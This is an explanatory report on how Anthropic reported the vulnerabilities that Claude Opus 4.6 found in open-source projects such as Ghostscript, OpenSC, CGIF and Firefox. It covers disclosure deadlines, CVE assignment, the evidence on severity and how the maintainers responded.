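# How Anthropic reported the 500-plus vulnerabilities found by Claude Opus 4.6 to open-source maintainers

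## What Anthropic announced and how flaws are reported privately

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use to cause harm) in open-source software. Anyone may read, use and change open-source code, and many companies and public bodies build on it, so a flaw in one small library can affect products whose owners have never heard of that library. Each project's maintainers review changes, publish releases and fix flaws, often without pay. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had only begun to send them private reports.

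The claim comes from a technical post by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* (2026). They wrote that they had "found and validated" the vulnerabilities, that reporting was under way and that the first patches were landing. They described three flaws in detail, in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF, all of which the maintainers had already fixed. For the rest they gave only the total, without listing the projects or saying how many reports they had sent. Withholding the details of an unfixed flaw is normal, since an attacker could use them, but names and dates can be published without those details. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, had been doing this in a trial since July 2025, announcing within about a week which vendor or project had received a report, for which product and when the deadline fell (Willis, 2025).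 Anthropic could at least have published the number of reports without exposing anybody.

The wording of the claim also changed slightly over the following month. On 20 February, when it launched a product called Claude Code Security, Anthropic wrote of "over 500 vulnerabilities" that had gone undetected for decades, whereas Carlini and colleagues had said that only some of them had. The company added that it was still working with maintainers on disclosure and triage, which means reproducing a suspected flaw, deciding whether it is real and judging how serious it is. On 6 March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the same findings zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

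The safest reading is that 500 is the number of flaws Anthropic's own reviewers had accepted by 5 February, not the number reported to maintainers or confirmed by them. Readers cannot work out those two numbers from later totals, because the public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) now keeps combines findings from several Claude models, including the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

### From private report to public advisory

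Anthropic was following a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maintainers privately before telling the public. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that has long mediated such cases, defines it as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while a fix is being prepared. If the public learns of a flaw before a fix is available, attackers benefit more than users do.

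A typical case runs as follows.

1. The finder sends a private report, by email or through a form on GitHub, the site that hosts many of these projects. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software*, written by a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, asks for the affected versions and lines of code, steps that reproduce the problem, an estimate of severity and, if possible, a patch.
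2. A maintainer acknowledges the report, ideally within a day or two, and tries to confirm it. The companion document for projects, OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, allows four verdicts: intended behaviour, ordinary bug, feature request or vulnerability. Only a vulnerability goes further along this path.
3. The two sides agree on how long to keep the matter private, and the maintainer writes and tests a fix out of public view.
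4. The project publishes a release that contains the fix.
5. With the release comes an advisory, a notice of which versions have the flaw and what users should do about it.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes the same day and sometimes weeks later, while users install the new version.

The last step can take far longer than the others. A flaw is "patched upstream" once the project has fixed its own code, but users who have not updated still run the old version.

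The third step is awkward for open-source projects because anyone can watch the code change. Google Project Zero (2019) treats a public patch as usually equivalent to a public disclosure, even when nobody has marked it as a security fix. Maintainers therefore work in private, but then fewer people look at the change, and OpenSSF noted that the private workspaces GitHub provides for this purpose could not run a project's automatic tests. According to GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*, maintainers by default receive no notification when somebody files a private report on the site, so a project that doesn't reply may not have seen the report.

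### Why there is a deadline, and why 90 days

Most finders limit how long they will keep a flaw private. The time between the private report and the date the finder may publish is called the disclosure window, or embargo.

The argument for a disclosure deadline is based largely on what happened without one. For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let software vendors decide when to publish vulnerabilities. Google Project Zero recalled that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Meanwhile, the team saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same vulnerabilities, so users were unknowingly exposed while disclosure was delayed.

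Project Zero settled on a 90-day deadline, and the rest of Google adopted it in 2015. Google (2015) called this a "middle-of-the-road" choice based on industry practice at the time, and pointed to another programme that allowed 120 days. OpenSSF's guide lists two stricter limits. A mailing list for Linux distributions allows at most 14 days, and CERT/CC publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. The 90-day deadline is therefore a flexible custom, and the guide repeats CERT/CC's advice to treat any stated period as the start of a negotiation. Under Project Zero's version, a vendor that fixes the flaw in time gets a further 30 days before the details are published, so that users can update. A vendor that is nearly ready can get a 14-day grace period.

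By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 1,927 reports made since it introduced the grace period in February 2015. Vendors and projects fixed 1,629 of the reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The other 60 went public without a patch.

An obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it hands the flaw to attackers. Project Zero answers that a *small number* of such publications makes little difference, because turning a report into a working attack takes a lot more effort, and anyone capable of that effort has other flaws to choose from. This is persuasive for sixty cases in a decade, but much less so if a finder reports hundreds of flaws at once and the recipients cannot keep up. Project Zero had made 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule in about eleven years by July 2025, and Anthropic announced nearly a quarter as many flaws in a single day. Carlini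 and colleagues warned that 90-day windows "may not hold up" against the speed and volume of flaws found by language models. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still applies a 90-day deadline to reports made before 1 January 2027.

### CVEs and GitHub advisories

Two kinds of label help outsiders follow a flaw once it is public. The older is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbered entry in a public catalogue. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that the catalogue dates from 1999 and that the MITRE corporation maintains it with sponsorship from the US government. MITRE shares the work of assigning numbers with other organisations, more than 400 in 40 countries by the CVE Program's count at its 25th anniversary. An organisation can reserve a number while the flaw is still private. It can also reject an entry, and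 a vendor that doesn't think the reported problem is a flaw can have the entry tagged as disputed. A CVE number therefore identifies a claim about a piece of software, usually a sound one, but does not show how dangerous the flaw is.

The second label is the GHSA, or GitHub Security Advisory. A maintainer opens a draft advisory that only invited people can see, discusses the flaw there, prepares the fix in a temporary private copy of the code and then publishes the advisory. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, GitHub then reviews the advisory, adds it to a database and may alert other projects that depend on the faulty code. GitHub can also assign a CVE number on request, usually after a review of up to three days.

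A flaw may carry both labels, one, or neither. OpenSSF recommends a CVE for any vulnerability in software that reaches users, but somebody has to request the number, and a maintainer in a hurry may simply fix the code. CVE counts are therefore a poor measure of how many reports led to fixes. In late February the news site The Register quoted Guy Azari, who had worked in security research at Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. According to Slashdot's *AI Can Find Hundreds of Software Bugs*, Azari said that maintainers had fixed only two or three of the 500 flaws and that none had a CVE. The first figure matches the three fixes that Anthropic had described publicly. But Azari was speaking less than three weeks after the announcement, and outsiders had no way to recognise fixes in projects that Anthropic had not named.

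### How Anthropic checked the findings

Carlini and colleagues gave Claude a virtual machine (a simulated computer) loaded with the latest versions of open-source projects. It had standard utilities, the programming language Python, and the debuggers and fuzzers that security researchers normally use. Fuzzers feed a program large amounts of random input to see what breaks. The researchers supplied no instructions for using these tools and no special software to guide the search, because they wanted to see what the model could do without such help.

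Anthropic had Claude look mainly for memory corruption, a class of flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, for example past the end of a buffer. It chose this class because software can confirm the flaws automatically. The program may crash when it reads the file that triggers the flaw, and if it doesn't, a tool called an address sanitizer can still catch the bad memory access. Logic errors are harder to confirm. If a permission check lets the wrong user in, the program keeps running normally, and someone has to argue that the behavior is wrong based on what the code was meant to do.

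Each crash was a possible vulnerability that had to be checked. Claude first critiqued the candidates, removed duplicates and reprioritised the rest. In the initial round, Anthropic's own security researchers then validated every vulnerability and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help with both jobs. Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* that either a staff member or an outside researcher had validated each flaw. VentureBeat later wrote that each one had both internal and external review, which is more than Carlini and colleagues had claimed.

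This procedure works well against invented bugs, because a reviewer who runs the program will see that it doesn't crash as reported. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a report that Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, received in May 2025. It looked credible and included a proof of concept and debugger output, but the function it described did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake.

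The biggest question left open after a crash is whether it matters. That depends on the project's threat model, meaning its view of who might attack the software and which inputs they control. A malformed file that crashes a desktop tool may be a nuisance, while the same file could take down a server that accepts uploads from strangers. A project may also already require callers of its library to check their own inputs, in which case the maintainer can fairly answer that the code works as intended. "High-severity" is the judgment of Anthropic's reviewers, and OpenSSF warns finders that maintainers may revise the score because they know the code best. Project Zero has found such disagreements rare, which is encouraging, though its reports came from a specialist team working much more slowly.

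The filter could not establish whether a flaw was new either. Claude could remove duplicates from the crashes it found, but it had no access to private reports already sent to a maintainer, so only the maintainer could say whether a flaw was previously unknown. Carlini and colleagues tuned the process to reduce false positives and focused on flaws that are easy to verify, so it missed others by design, and the 500 are not a complete survey of the flaws in the code. They also did not report how many candidates they started with, so readers cannot work out how often the model was wrong before humans checked its findings.

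### A hard audience

Anthropic took this care to help maintainers, who have very little time. According to OpenSSF, groups of one or two people write most open-source code, and they may have no way to test a security fix properly. In a Tidelift survey covered in Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of maintainers were unpaid hobbyists.

Maintainers were also receiving many bad reports by early 2026. At the FOSDEM conference, around the time of Anthropic's announcement, Stenberg said that about one in six security reports to curl used to describe a real flaw, but that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30 as people sent in whatever a chatbot gave them. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January because of this. Stenberg still saw value in AI tools, which Brockmeier notes had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods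 had missed. He thought much less of the patches they proposed, which is a reason to take Anthropic's hand-written patches seriously. Even so, a maintainer who opened one of Anthropic's reports at the time had to reproduce the crash before knowing whether the flaw was real.

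## Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF, the three reports made public first

In February 2026, outsiders could follow only three of the 500 flaws, those in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF. Carlini and colleagues chose them to show what a language model can do that older tools cannot, so they are not a random sample and may not be the most dangerous. The code changes that fixed them are public, so anyone can see when the fixes reached a release and get some idea of how seriously the maintainers took the flaws.

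### Ghostscript and an incomplete fix

Ghostscript reads PostScript and PDF documents and turns them into images or printer data. Artifex Software owns it and distributes an open-source and a commercial version. PostScript is a programming language, so opening a PostScript document means running a program that a stranger may have written. The maintainers have spent years limiting what such a program can do. The release notes of May 2026 mention one command that they had removed because they saw essentially no way to secure it (Ghostscript, 2026).

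Claude first tried fuzzing Ghostscript and then reading its code, but neither method found anything. It then turned to the project's Git history, the log of every past change to the code, and came across a change that had fixed a security problem. Claude worked out what the fix did and searched for other places in the code that called the same function. One of them still lacked the fix. Claude confirmed the flaw by building a file that crashed Ghostscript.

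Some readers thought Anthropic was taking credit for somebody else's discovery. The journalist Dan Goodin had asked security specialists what they made of the announcement in a social media post, *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, under the username dangoodin. A user called rootwyrm pointed to a Ghostscript vulnerability from 2024 and argued that Claude had merely found the fix for it. Another user, leberschnitzel, replied that Claude had used the old fix as a clue and looked for the same mistake elsewhere. Leberschnitzel's reading matches what Carlini and colleagues wrote. It also fits the maintainers' later change, which would have been unnecessary if the 2024 fix had been complete.

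The method is old. In the same thread, David Chisnall mentioned Coccinelle, a tool that searches code for patterns resembling a known bug. He also mentioned the OpenBSD project's policy that anyone who finds a security bug should look for similar ones and fix them all, since people who make a mistake once tend to make it again. Chisnall said that few projects do this search because it takes too much human time, and that a language model could do it with less effort. That seems to be what was new in the Ghostscript case.

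The maintainers fixed the remaining call in the main code. Their note on the change cites entry 709080 in the project's bug tracker. They kept that entry private, so outsiders could read the fix but not the discussion of it.

### OpenSC and the unchecked strings

OpenSC lets programs communicate with smart cards, the chip cards that people use to log in or sign documents. SUSE Package Hub lists Firefox and the email program Thunderbird among the applications that can use it. Jakub Jelen and Veronika Hanulíková sign most of the project's recent release announcements.

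Fuzzing and reading the code failed here too. Claude then searched for functions that often cause trouble and found a place that called one of them, `strcat`, several times in a row. In the programming language C, `strcat` adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking whether the result fits in the memory reserved for it. If the programmer doesn't check either and the text is too long, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow.

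Programmers have known about `strcat` for decades, and a user in Goodin's thread, FritzAdalis, thought that existing scanners should have caught this one. They may well have. A scanner can easily list every `strcat` call in a program, but it is hard to tell which ones matter. Most are harmless because no attacker can make the text long enough to overflow the buffer. Fuzzers were little help because, as Carlini and colleagues noted, the program reaches this line only when many conditions hold, so random inputs rarely got there. Claude could focus on the line and reason about it.

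Carlini and colleagues mention a crashing file for Ghostscript and a working demonstration for CGIF. They mention neither for OpenSC, although they say their checks were generally based on crashes. The OpenSC team replaced `strcat` with `strlcat`, a variant that takes the size of the buffer and truncates text that doesn't fit.

### CGIF and the compression that adds data

CGIF is a small, free-to-use C library for writing GIF images and animations, hosted on GitHub by the user dloebl. It is much less prominent than the other two projects. According to releasealert.dev's *dloebl/cgif*, 147 GitHub users had bookmarked it.

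GIF images use a compression method called LZW. The encoder reads the pixels in order and builds a dictionary of the sequences it has read. When a sequence repeats, the encoder writes one code for all of it. For example, it writes a row of seven pixels, ABABABA, where A and B are two colours, as four codes. The first two codes stand for A and B. By then the dictionary contains AB, so the third code covers the next two pixels, and the fourth covers the last three, ABA.

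If nothing repeats, every pixel needs its own code. An image of *n* pixels then needs *n* codes, plus a "clear" code at the start, which marks an empty dictionary, and a termination code at the end. CGIF reserved memory for exactly that:

*n* + 2 codes

This looks like a safe upper limit, but the dictionary has a fixed size. When it fills up, the encoder writes another clear code and starts a new dictionary. If this happens *N* times, the worst case becomes:

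*n* + *N* + 2 codes

CGIF had left out *N*, the number of resets. This does no harm on most images, because compression saves far more codes than the resets add. The output overruns the buffer when there are more resets than codes saved. An attacker therefore needs a picture with very little repetition, large enough to fill the dictionary many times.

The missing term comes from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), one of the "finding cards" the company publishes about individual flaws after they are fixed. Carlini and colleagues had described the error more loosely, as an assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. They were more impressed that Claude proved the mistake than that it spotted it, because the proof required understanding how LZW works and how GIF uses it.

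This kind of flaw is especially hard for fuzzers to find. The better ones keep any input that reaches a new line or branch of the code and vary it further. That doesn't help here, because a reasonably large ordinary image already runs every line involved. An image that triggers the flaw differs only in the order and number of the steps. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that tests could have exercised every line and branch of CGIF and still missed the flaw.

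CGIF writes GIFs but does not read them, so opening a malicious GIF would not trigger the vulnerability. On the card, Anthropic gives the example of an image-processing service that converts other people's pictures to GIF. The company sent the report on 19 January 2026, and the maintainer published a fix the same day.

### How outsiders traced the fixes

The February post contained no CVE numbers and no links to the fixes. GossiTheDog, a user in Goodin's thread, complained that readers could not check Anthropic's claims, and others began searching the projects' code. FritzAdalis soon found what looked like the fixes in Ghostscript and OpenSC, and noticed several recent changes to the LZW code in CGIF.

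Goodin listed Ghostscript, OpenSC, lzw and CGIF as projects that had received reports, and asked whether anyone knew of more. LZW is the compression method inside CGIF, so he had listed only the three projects Anthropic had already named.

On 20 February, Joe Malcolm (2026) described the same search in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a post to oss-security, a public mailing list on flaws in open-source software. Malcolm linked a fix for each project and found that none of the three flaws seemed to have a CVE number. Only CGIF had released its fix, in version 0.5.1. The newest releases of the other two were Ghostscript 10.06.0, from September 2025, and OpenSC 0.26.1. Carlini and colleagues had written that maintainers had patched all three flaws. The fixes were in the code, but anyone who downloaded the latest release of Ghostscript or OpenSC that day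 still got the flaw.

Malcolm did not know whether the missing numbers meant that the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how important the findings were, and he wondered whether the rest of the 500 lacked numbers too.

Eli Schwartz (2026), writing from an address at the Linux distribution Gentoo, replied five hours later. He quoted the explanation that accompanied the OpenSC change, which described `strcat` as "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs" and proposed the "safe" `strlcat` (the quotation marks around "safe" are in the original). Schwartz concluded that the maintainers saw the change as pointless and made it only because they were tired of "security report harassment" and hoped that automated tools would leave them alone.

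This is plausible, but the quotation does not fully support it. Whoever wrote the explanation was clearly annoyed by the attention `strcat` attracts, and did not describe an attack or thank anyone for a discovery. But a maintainer who thought the report was correct and wanted to remove the whole class of problem at once could have written the same words. Schwartz's message is the last in the archived thread, so neither the OpenSC team nor Anthropic settled the matter in it.

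Schwartz has some independent support. In the thread dangoodin started, a user called reverseics reported analysing the "first" flaw in Anthropic's post and finding nothing an attacker could exploit, even though the old code used "unsafe" functions. Ghostscript comes first in the post, but the remark about unsafe functions fits OpenSC much better. One person's failure to find an attack does not prove that none exists, but of the three flaws, OpenSC's has the weakest public evidence of danger.

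### Why the fixes had no CVE numbers

At least two of the projects do use CVEs, so the explanation can't be that all three ignore them. The Ghostscript website links to a list of the CVEs the project has fixed. For OpenSC, *package/opensc* (Perale, 2026) lists several CVEs from 2025 that the next release fixed, including two that could make the program write past the end of a buffer. One of these also has an advisory on the project's GitHub page, according to Debian's *CVE-2025-66215*. CGIF has a CVE for a different flaw, an integer overflow that affected versions up to 0.5.2, so somebody had requested a number for this library at least once.

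Slow releases explain more, especially for OpenSC. Malcolm had found nothing newer than 2024 on the project's security page. Yet the fix for CVE-2025-66215 has a lower number in the project's sequence of code changes than the `strcat` fix, so the team had opened it earlier. By 20 February, OpenSC was therefore already working on at least one vulnerability that had a 2025 CVE number but no published advisory. The team appears to hold its advisories back until a release is close, so the lack of recent advisories in February was poor evidence that the maintainers had dismissed Anthropic's report.

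The delay cannot explain why CGIF still had no CVE on Anthropic's card in July, since CGIF released its fix within a day. The maintainer may have thought a CVE unnecessary, or may not have considered it. But a finder can also request one, and Anthropic, which has far more staff than a small GIF library, could have done so.

The evidence on severity also comes mostly from OpenSC. In May, the security firm VulnCheck, one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, published an entry for another OpenSC flaw and credited it to "Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic". According to VulnCheck's *OpenSC < 0.27.0-rc1 Stack Buffer Overflow* (2026), the flaw became public on 26 January, ten days before the announcement of the 500. To exploit it, an attacker must be physically present and insert a specially prepared smart card or USB device that returns a web address longer than 118 bytes. VulnCheck scored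 the flaw 1 out of 10 on the current version of CVSS, the usual scale for severity, and 3.8 on the previous version, both of which count as low.

VulnCheck's entry does not name a model and points to a different code change from the one Schwartz linked, so this is probably not the `strcat` flaw. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it is one of the 500. If it is, Anthropic's reviewers called a flaw "high-severity" that an outside firm rated near the bottom of the scale. That gap would be understandable, because a memory overflow looks serious in the code, but much of OpenSC's input comes from a card that somebody has to plug in, and an attacker at the computer often has easier options. Debian likewise called CVE-2025-66215 a "minor issue", although it is also a write past the end of a buffer.

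The numbers are missing for different reasons. In OpenSC, the timing of releases explains the silence in February, and low severity is a likely reason nobody hurried afterwards. For CGIF, it looks as if no one asked for one. The Ghostscript team was still between releases and kept its discussion private, and its opinion of the flaw is unknown.

### From the code to the users

OpenSC moved first. Jelen (2026) announced a test version, 0.27.0-rc1, on 24 February, four days after Malcolm's message and more than thirteen months after the previous release, in January 2025. The test version almost certainly contained the `strcat` fix, which was already in the main code. After another test version in March, Jelen announced 0.27.1 on 31 March and asked users to update because the team had fixed several "potentially security relevant issues". People who wait for finished releases therefore got the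 new code 54 days after the post of 5 February.

Linux users, however, usually get software like OpenSC from their distribution rather than from the project, which adds another delay. Fedora was quick, perhaps because Jelen also maintains the OpenSC package there. According to Red Hat Bugzilla's *opensc-0.27.1 is available* (2026), the update was out by 9 April, and Fedora marked it as a low-severity security update. Debian put 0.27.1 into its development version but left 0.26.1 in its stable version, trixie, because it had decided that CVE-2025-66215 did not justify a special update. Distributions sometimes add single fixes to an old version, so a low version number does not prove that a flaw is still there. But a stable Debian system was clearly not going to receive every fix the OpenSC team had made.

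The date Ghostscript released its fix is less certain. Its notes for version 10.07.1 link to a change log for 10.07.0, so there was probably an intermediate release after 20 February, which would normally have included everything in the main code by then. One copy of the notes dates version 10.07.1 to 7 May, and another from Ghostscript (2026) dates it to 19 May. Users of official releases therefore waited between a few weeks and three and a half months after Anthropic had called the flaw patched, and attackers could read the fix during that time.

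### The later reports from Trail of Bits

Ghostscript and OpenSC both received further reports from Anthropic in March and April through Trail of Bits, a security firm that Anthropic had engaged to check findings, write patches and contact maintainers. Anthropic credits the findings on the published cards to Claude Mythos Preview, so they do not count towards the 500 that it announced for Opus 4.6.

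The card for Ghostscript is the most informative, because it reproduces the letter from Trail of Bits. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript*, the firm wrote to the project on 5 April about six buffer overflows, all rated high. The letter gives the file and line number of each. An attached zip archive contained a technical analysis, an input that triggers each flaw, and a proposed patch with tests to check that the mistake does not return.

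The report gave maintainers the commands to reproduce the error. One builds Ghostscript with checks for bad memory accesses, and another runs the test input and shows the error. After applying the patch, maintainers could repeat the test to see whether the error was gone. Anthropic explained that Claude had found the flaws and that its staff had confirmed each one. It also offered to submit the patches in whatever way the project preferred, and set a 90-day disclosure window that could be extended by 14 days.

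The report contains nearly everything one could ask of a bug report, but six high-severity flaws in one message is still a lot to take in, and "high" again depends on how people use the program. Three of the six are in output drivers. Two are in the driver for CUPS, the printing system on most Linux computers, and one is in a driver for a family of laser printers. Since version 10.04.0, a document can no longer choose its own output driver by default, so an attacker could reach these three flaws only where somebody had already set Ghostscript up to use the affected driver. That setup is normal on a print server but would be strange on a website that turns PDFs into preview images.

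The Ghostscript team acknowledged the letter on the day it arrived, and Anthropic recorded a patch 46 days later, on 21 May. The patch date fits the later of the two dates for version 10.07.1, whose notes mention "a number of potential security issues" without identifying them. The maintainers published no severity rating of their own.

The OpenSC findings were less serious. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) describes a function that copies text from a configuration file into a 32-byte buffer without checking the text's length. VulnCheck's *OpenSC < 0.27.0 Buffer Overrun in do_key_value() via profile.c* (2026) explains that the overflow happens when someone sets up a card with a doctored configuration file. Claude, Trail of Bits and the maintainers all rated its severity low. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2BX2DMM1 · opensc* (2026), the program does not check that a smart card's answer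 is a reasonable length. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DD4RKCBA · opensc* (2026) describes a loop over a card's access rules that can run past the end of the list.

The table sets these cards beside the one for CGIF, which went to the maintainer without Trail of Bits. All dates are from 2026.

| Finding | Sent | Patch recorded | Claude's severity | Trail of Bits' severity | Maintainer's severity | CVE on card |
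|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGIF, LZW buffer | 19 January | 19 January | high | none | none | none |
| OpenSC, configuration file | 3 March | 29 March | low | low | low | CVE-2026-40528 |
| OpenSC, card response | 25 March | 29 March | medium | medium | none | none |
| OpenSC, access rules | 25 March | 29 March | medium | medium | none | none |
| Ghostscript, CUPS driver | 5 April | 21 May | high | high | none | none |

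Trail of Bits agreed with Claude's rating in all four cases it handled. The maintainers fixed the code every time but gave a rating only once, for the flaw that everybody considered minor. In the other cases they may have agreed, disagreed but seen no use in arguing, or never been asked.

For all three OpenSC flaws, the recorded patch date is also the date Anthropic entered the finding in its tracker, so the fixes may be a little older. VulnCheck gives 30 March as the day the configuration-file flaw became public, which is close to the recorded patch date. Anthropic's cards list the OpenSC team as acknowledging the reports on 9 May, about six weeks after fixing the flaws, and the CGIF maintainer as doing so on 8 May, 109 days after releasing the fix. The maintainers had obviously read the reports by the time they published fixes, so these entries probably show when Anthropic updated its records.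 Using them to measure how fast maintainers respond would make these two projects look far slower than they were.

The model name on the CGIF card is doubtful for a similar reason. Anthropic credits that flaw to Mythos Preview as well, but Carlini and colleagues had credited Opus 4.6 with what is, by its description, the same flaw. Both models may have found it. But Anthropic created all five records within 41 seconds on the evening of 29 March, which suggests someone imported them in bulk, and a bulk import could easily have put one model's name on all five. Anthropic also states on the card that nobody had yet reproduced the flaw by running the program, although the February post praised Claude for doing that.

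Each card also carries a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the text that Anthropic committed to before it revealed the details. Anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not changed the text since. Anthropic made the commitment for CGIF on 8 May, so the hash can confirm what the company had written by then, but not which model found the flaw the previous December.

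## Firefox, a project with paid staff that asked for reports in bulk

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said much more in public about Anthropic's reports than the maintainers of Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF, who said almost nothing. It also published a severity rating for each vulnerability, which makes Firefox the best-documented case of reporting with Opus 4.6. The case is unusually favourable because Mozilla employs security engineers and asked Anthropic to send everything Claude had found.

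### From one flaw to 112 reports

The work began as a test of the model. In late 2025, Anthropic noticed that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a harder test, so they collected old Firefox CVEs and had Claude look for those flaws in old versions of the code. Opus 4.6 reproduced many of them, but the researchers could not rule out that the flaws had been in its training data, so they had it look for new ones in the current version.

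They started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Researchers can study it separately from the rest of Firefox, and flaws there matter because it routinely runs untrusted code. After twenty minutes Claude reported a use-after-free, a kind of memory corruption in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker who gets other data into the released memory may be able to control what the program does next.

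One researcher confirmed the flaw on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues then also confirmed it. They filed it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, with a description and a patch that Claude had written and they had checked. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

The researchers were still sorting through these when Mozilla got in touch. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, asked "What else do you have? Send us more", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security*. The two teams compared their procedures, and Anthropic sent a few more flaws it had checked by hand. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to submit the rest in bulk without validating each one, even if it wasn't sure a crash had anything to do with security.

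Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and filed 112 reports. According to the Journal, the two weeks of scanning took place in January, before Opus 4.6 was released.

Reporting "without validating" was less lax than it sounds, because Mozilla's engineers received test cases they could run to see whether the program crashed. Anthropic skipped the human judgement of whether a crash amounted to a vulnerability, which Mozilla was better placed to make.

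### What Mozilla made of the reports

Mozilla decided that 22 of the 112 reports described vulnerabilities and gave each a CVE number. In its advisory for Firefox 148, Mozilla (2026) rated 14 of them high, seven moderate and one low. Thirteen were use-after-free flaws. Nine were in the JavaScript engine, and the other 13 were in other parts of the browser, such as audio handling, image handling and the network cache. For comparison, Mozilla patched 73 high or critical flaws in all of 2025.

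Firefox 148 came out on 24 February 2026 with fixes for all 22 vulnerabilities. If the scanning took place in January, users got the fixes at most 54 days after the first report, well inside the usual 90-day window. The advisory credits seven people "using Claude from Anthropic", but Mozilla seems to have added the credit later. In the Hacker News thread *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the user mmsc recalled that people had been wondering who found 22 vulnerabilities in a single release.

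The other 90 reports described ordinary bugs, most of which Mozilla had fixed by early March. Many of the less serious findings were assertion failures. An assertion is a check that stops the program when something happens that the programmers believed impossible. Fuzzers also find many assertion failures, as Mozilla noted in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, but Claude also found kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

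So about one report in five described a vulnerability, only slightly better than the one in six that Daniel Stenberg remembered from curl's better years. Mozilla was still delighted, because the remaining reports were useful too. A Firefox engineer explained on Hacker News that the team wants to fix every assertion failure, even harmless ones, because assertions only help find complicated bugs if the code is otherwise free of failures.

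Mozilla gave the 14 "high" ratings to flaws that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla generally looks at the symptoms of a crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit certain kinds of memory error with enough effort, rather than building an attack to find out. This is quick and errs on the side of caution.

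It also means a "high" flaw is usually not enough to take over someone's computer. Firefox runs the contents of web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and an attacker normally needs a second flaw to get out of it. Anthropic tested whether Claude could exploit the reported flaws. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, Claude produced working exploits for only two of the flaws, and only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed the sandbox.

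Some readers thought flaws like these should not count as vulnerabilities. On Hacker News, a user called kingkilr, who works at Anthropic and used to work at Mozilla, replied that Firefox has never required a complete attack before calling something a vulnerability. This is the better view, since attackers can keep half of an attack until they find the other half. More importantly for the reports, Mozilla had already written down its criteria, so nobody had to guess what the maintainers thought of a finding, as outsiders did with OpenSC.

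Claude found about a third of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in February. Mozilla's later chart of individual fixes shows between 60 and 70 that month, and Claude found 22 of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* gave a higher share, 42%, because it counted CVEs, of which there were 52. At the time, Mozilla bundled flaws that its own staff had found under shared CVE numbers, while each of Claude's had its own. Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory flaw found internally, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warned that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

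The total of 22 may not be final either. In May, Mozilla mentioned three more CVEs for bugs that Anthropic had sent "a couple months ago". It did not say which model found them or whether they were among the 112 reports.

### Whether the 22 belong to the 500

Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) counted all 112 reports among the 500 flaws that Anthropic had announced in February. That can't be right, because the 500 were supposed to be high-severity vulnerabilities that Anthropic had validated, and 90 of the 112 reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

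Anthropic itself never said whether the 500 included the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues mentioned the 500 in one paragraph and the Firefox findings in the next, without connecting them. They also called Firefox a harder test than the open-source software they had used before, which suggests that the 500 came from other projects. The scanning came before the announcement, so the dates don't rule out either possibility.

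The answer makes little difference to the total, since 22 is less than 5% of 500. It matters more for how people interpret the Firefox story, because they can infer very little from Mozilla's quick fixes about what happened to the other several hundred flaws.

### The work at Mozilla

Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes within hours of confirming the first findings. Grinstead told Axios that the reports were "a large influx" and that Mozilla had mobilised as it would for an incident response, the effort an organisation makes when it is under attack. Mozilla called in several engineering teams to confirm the findings and write patches.

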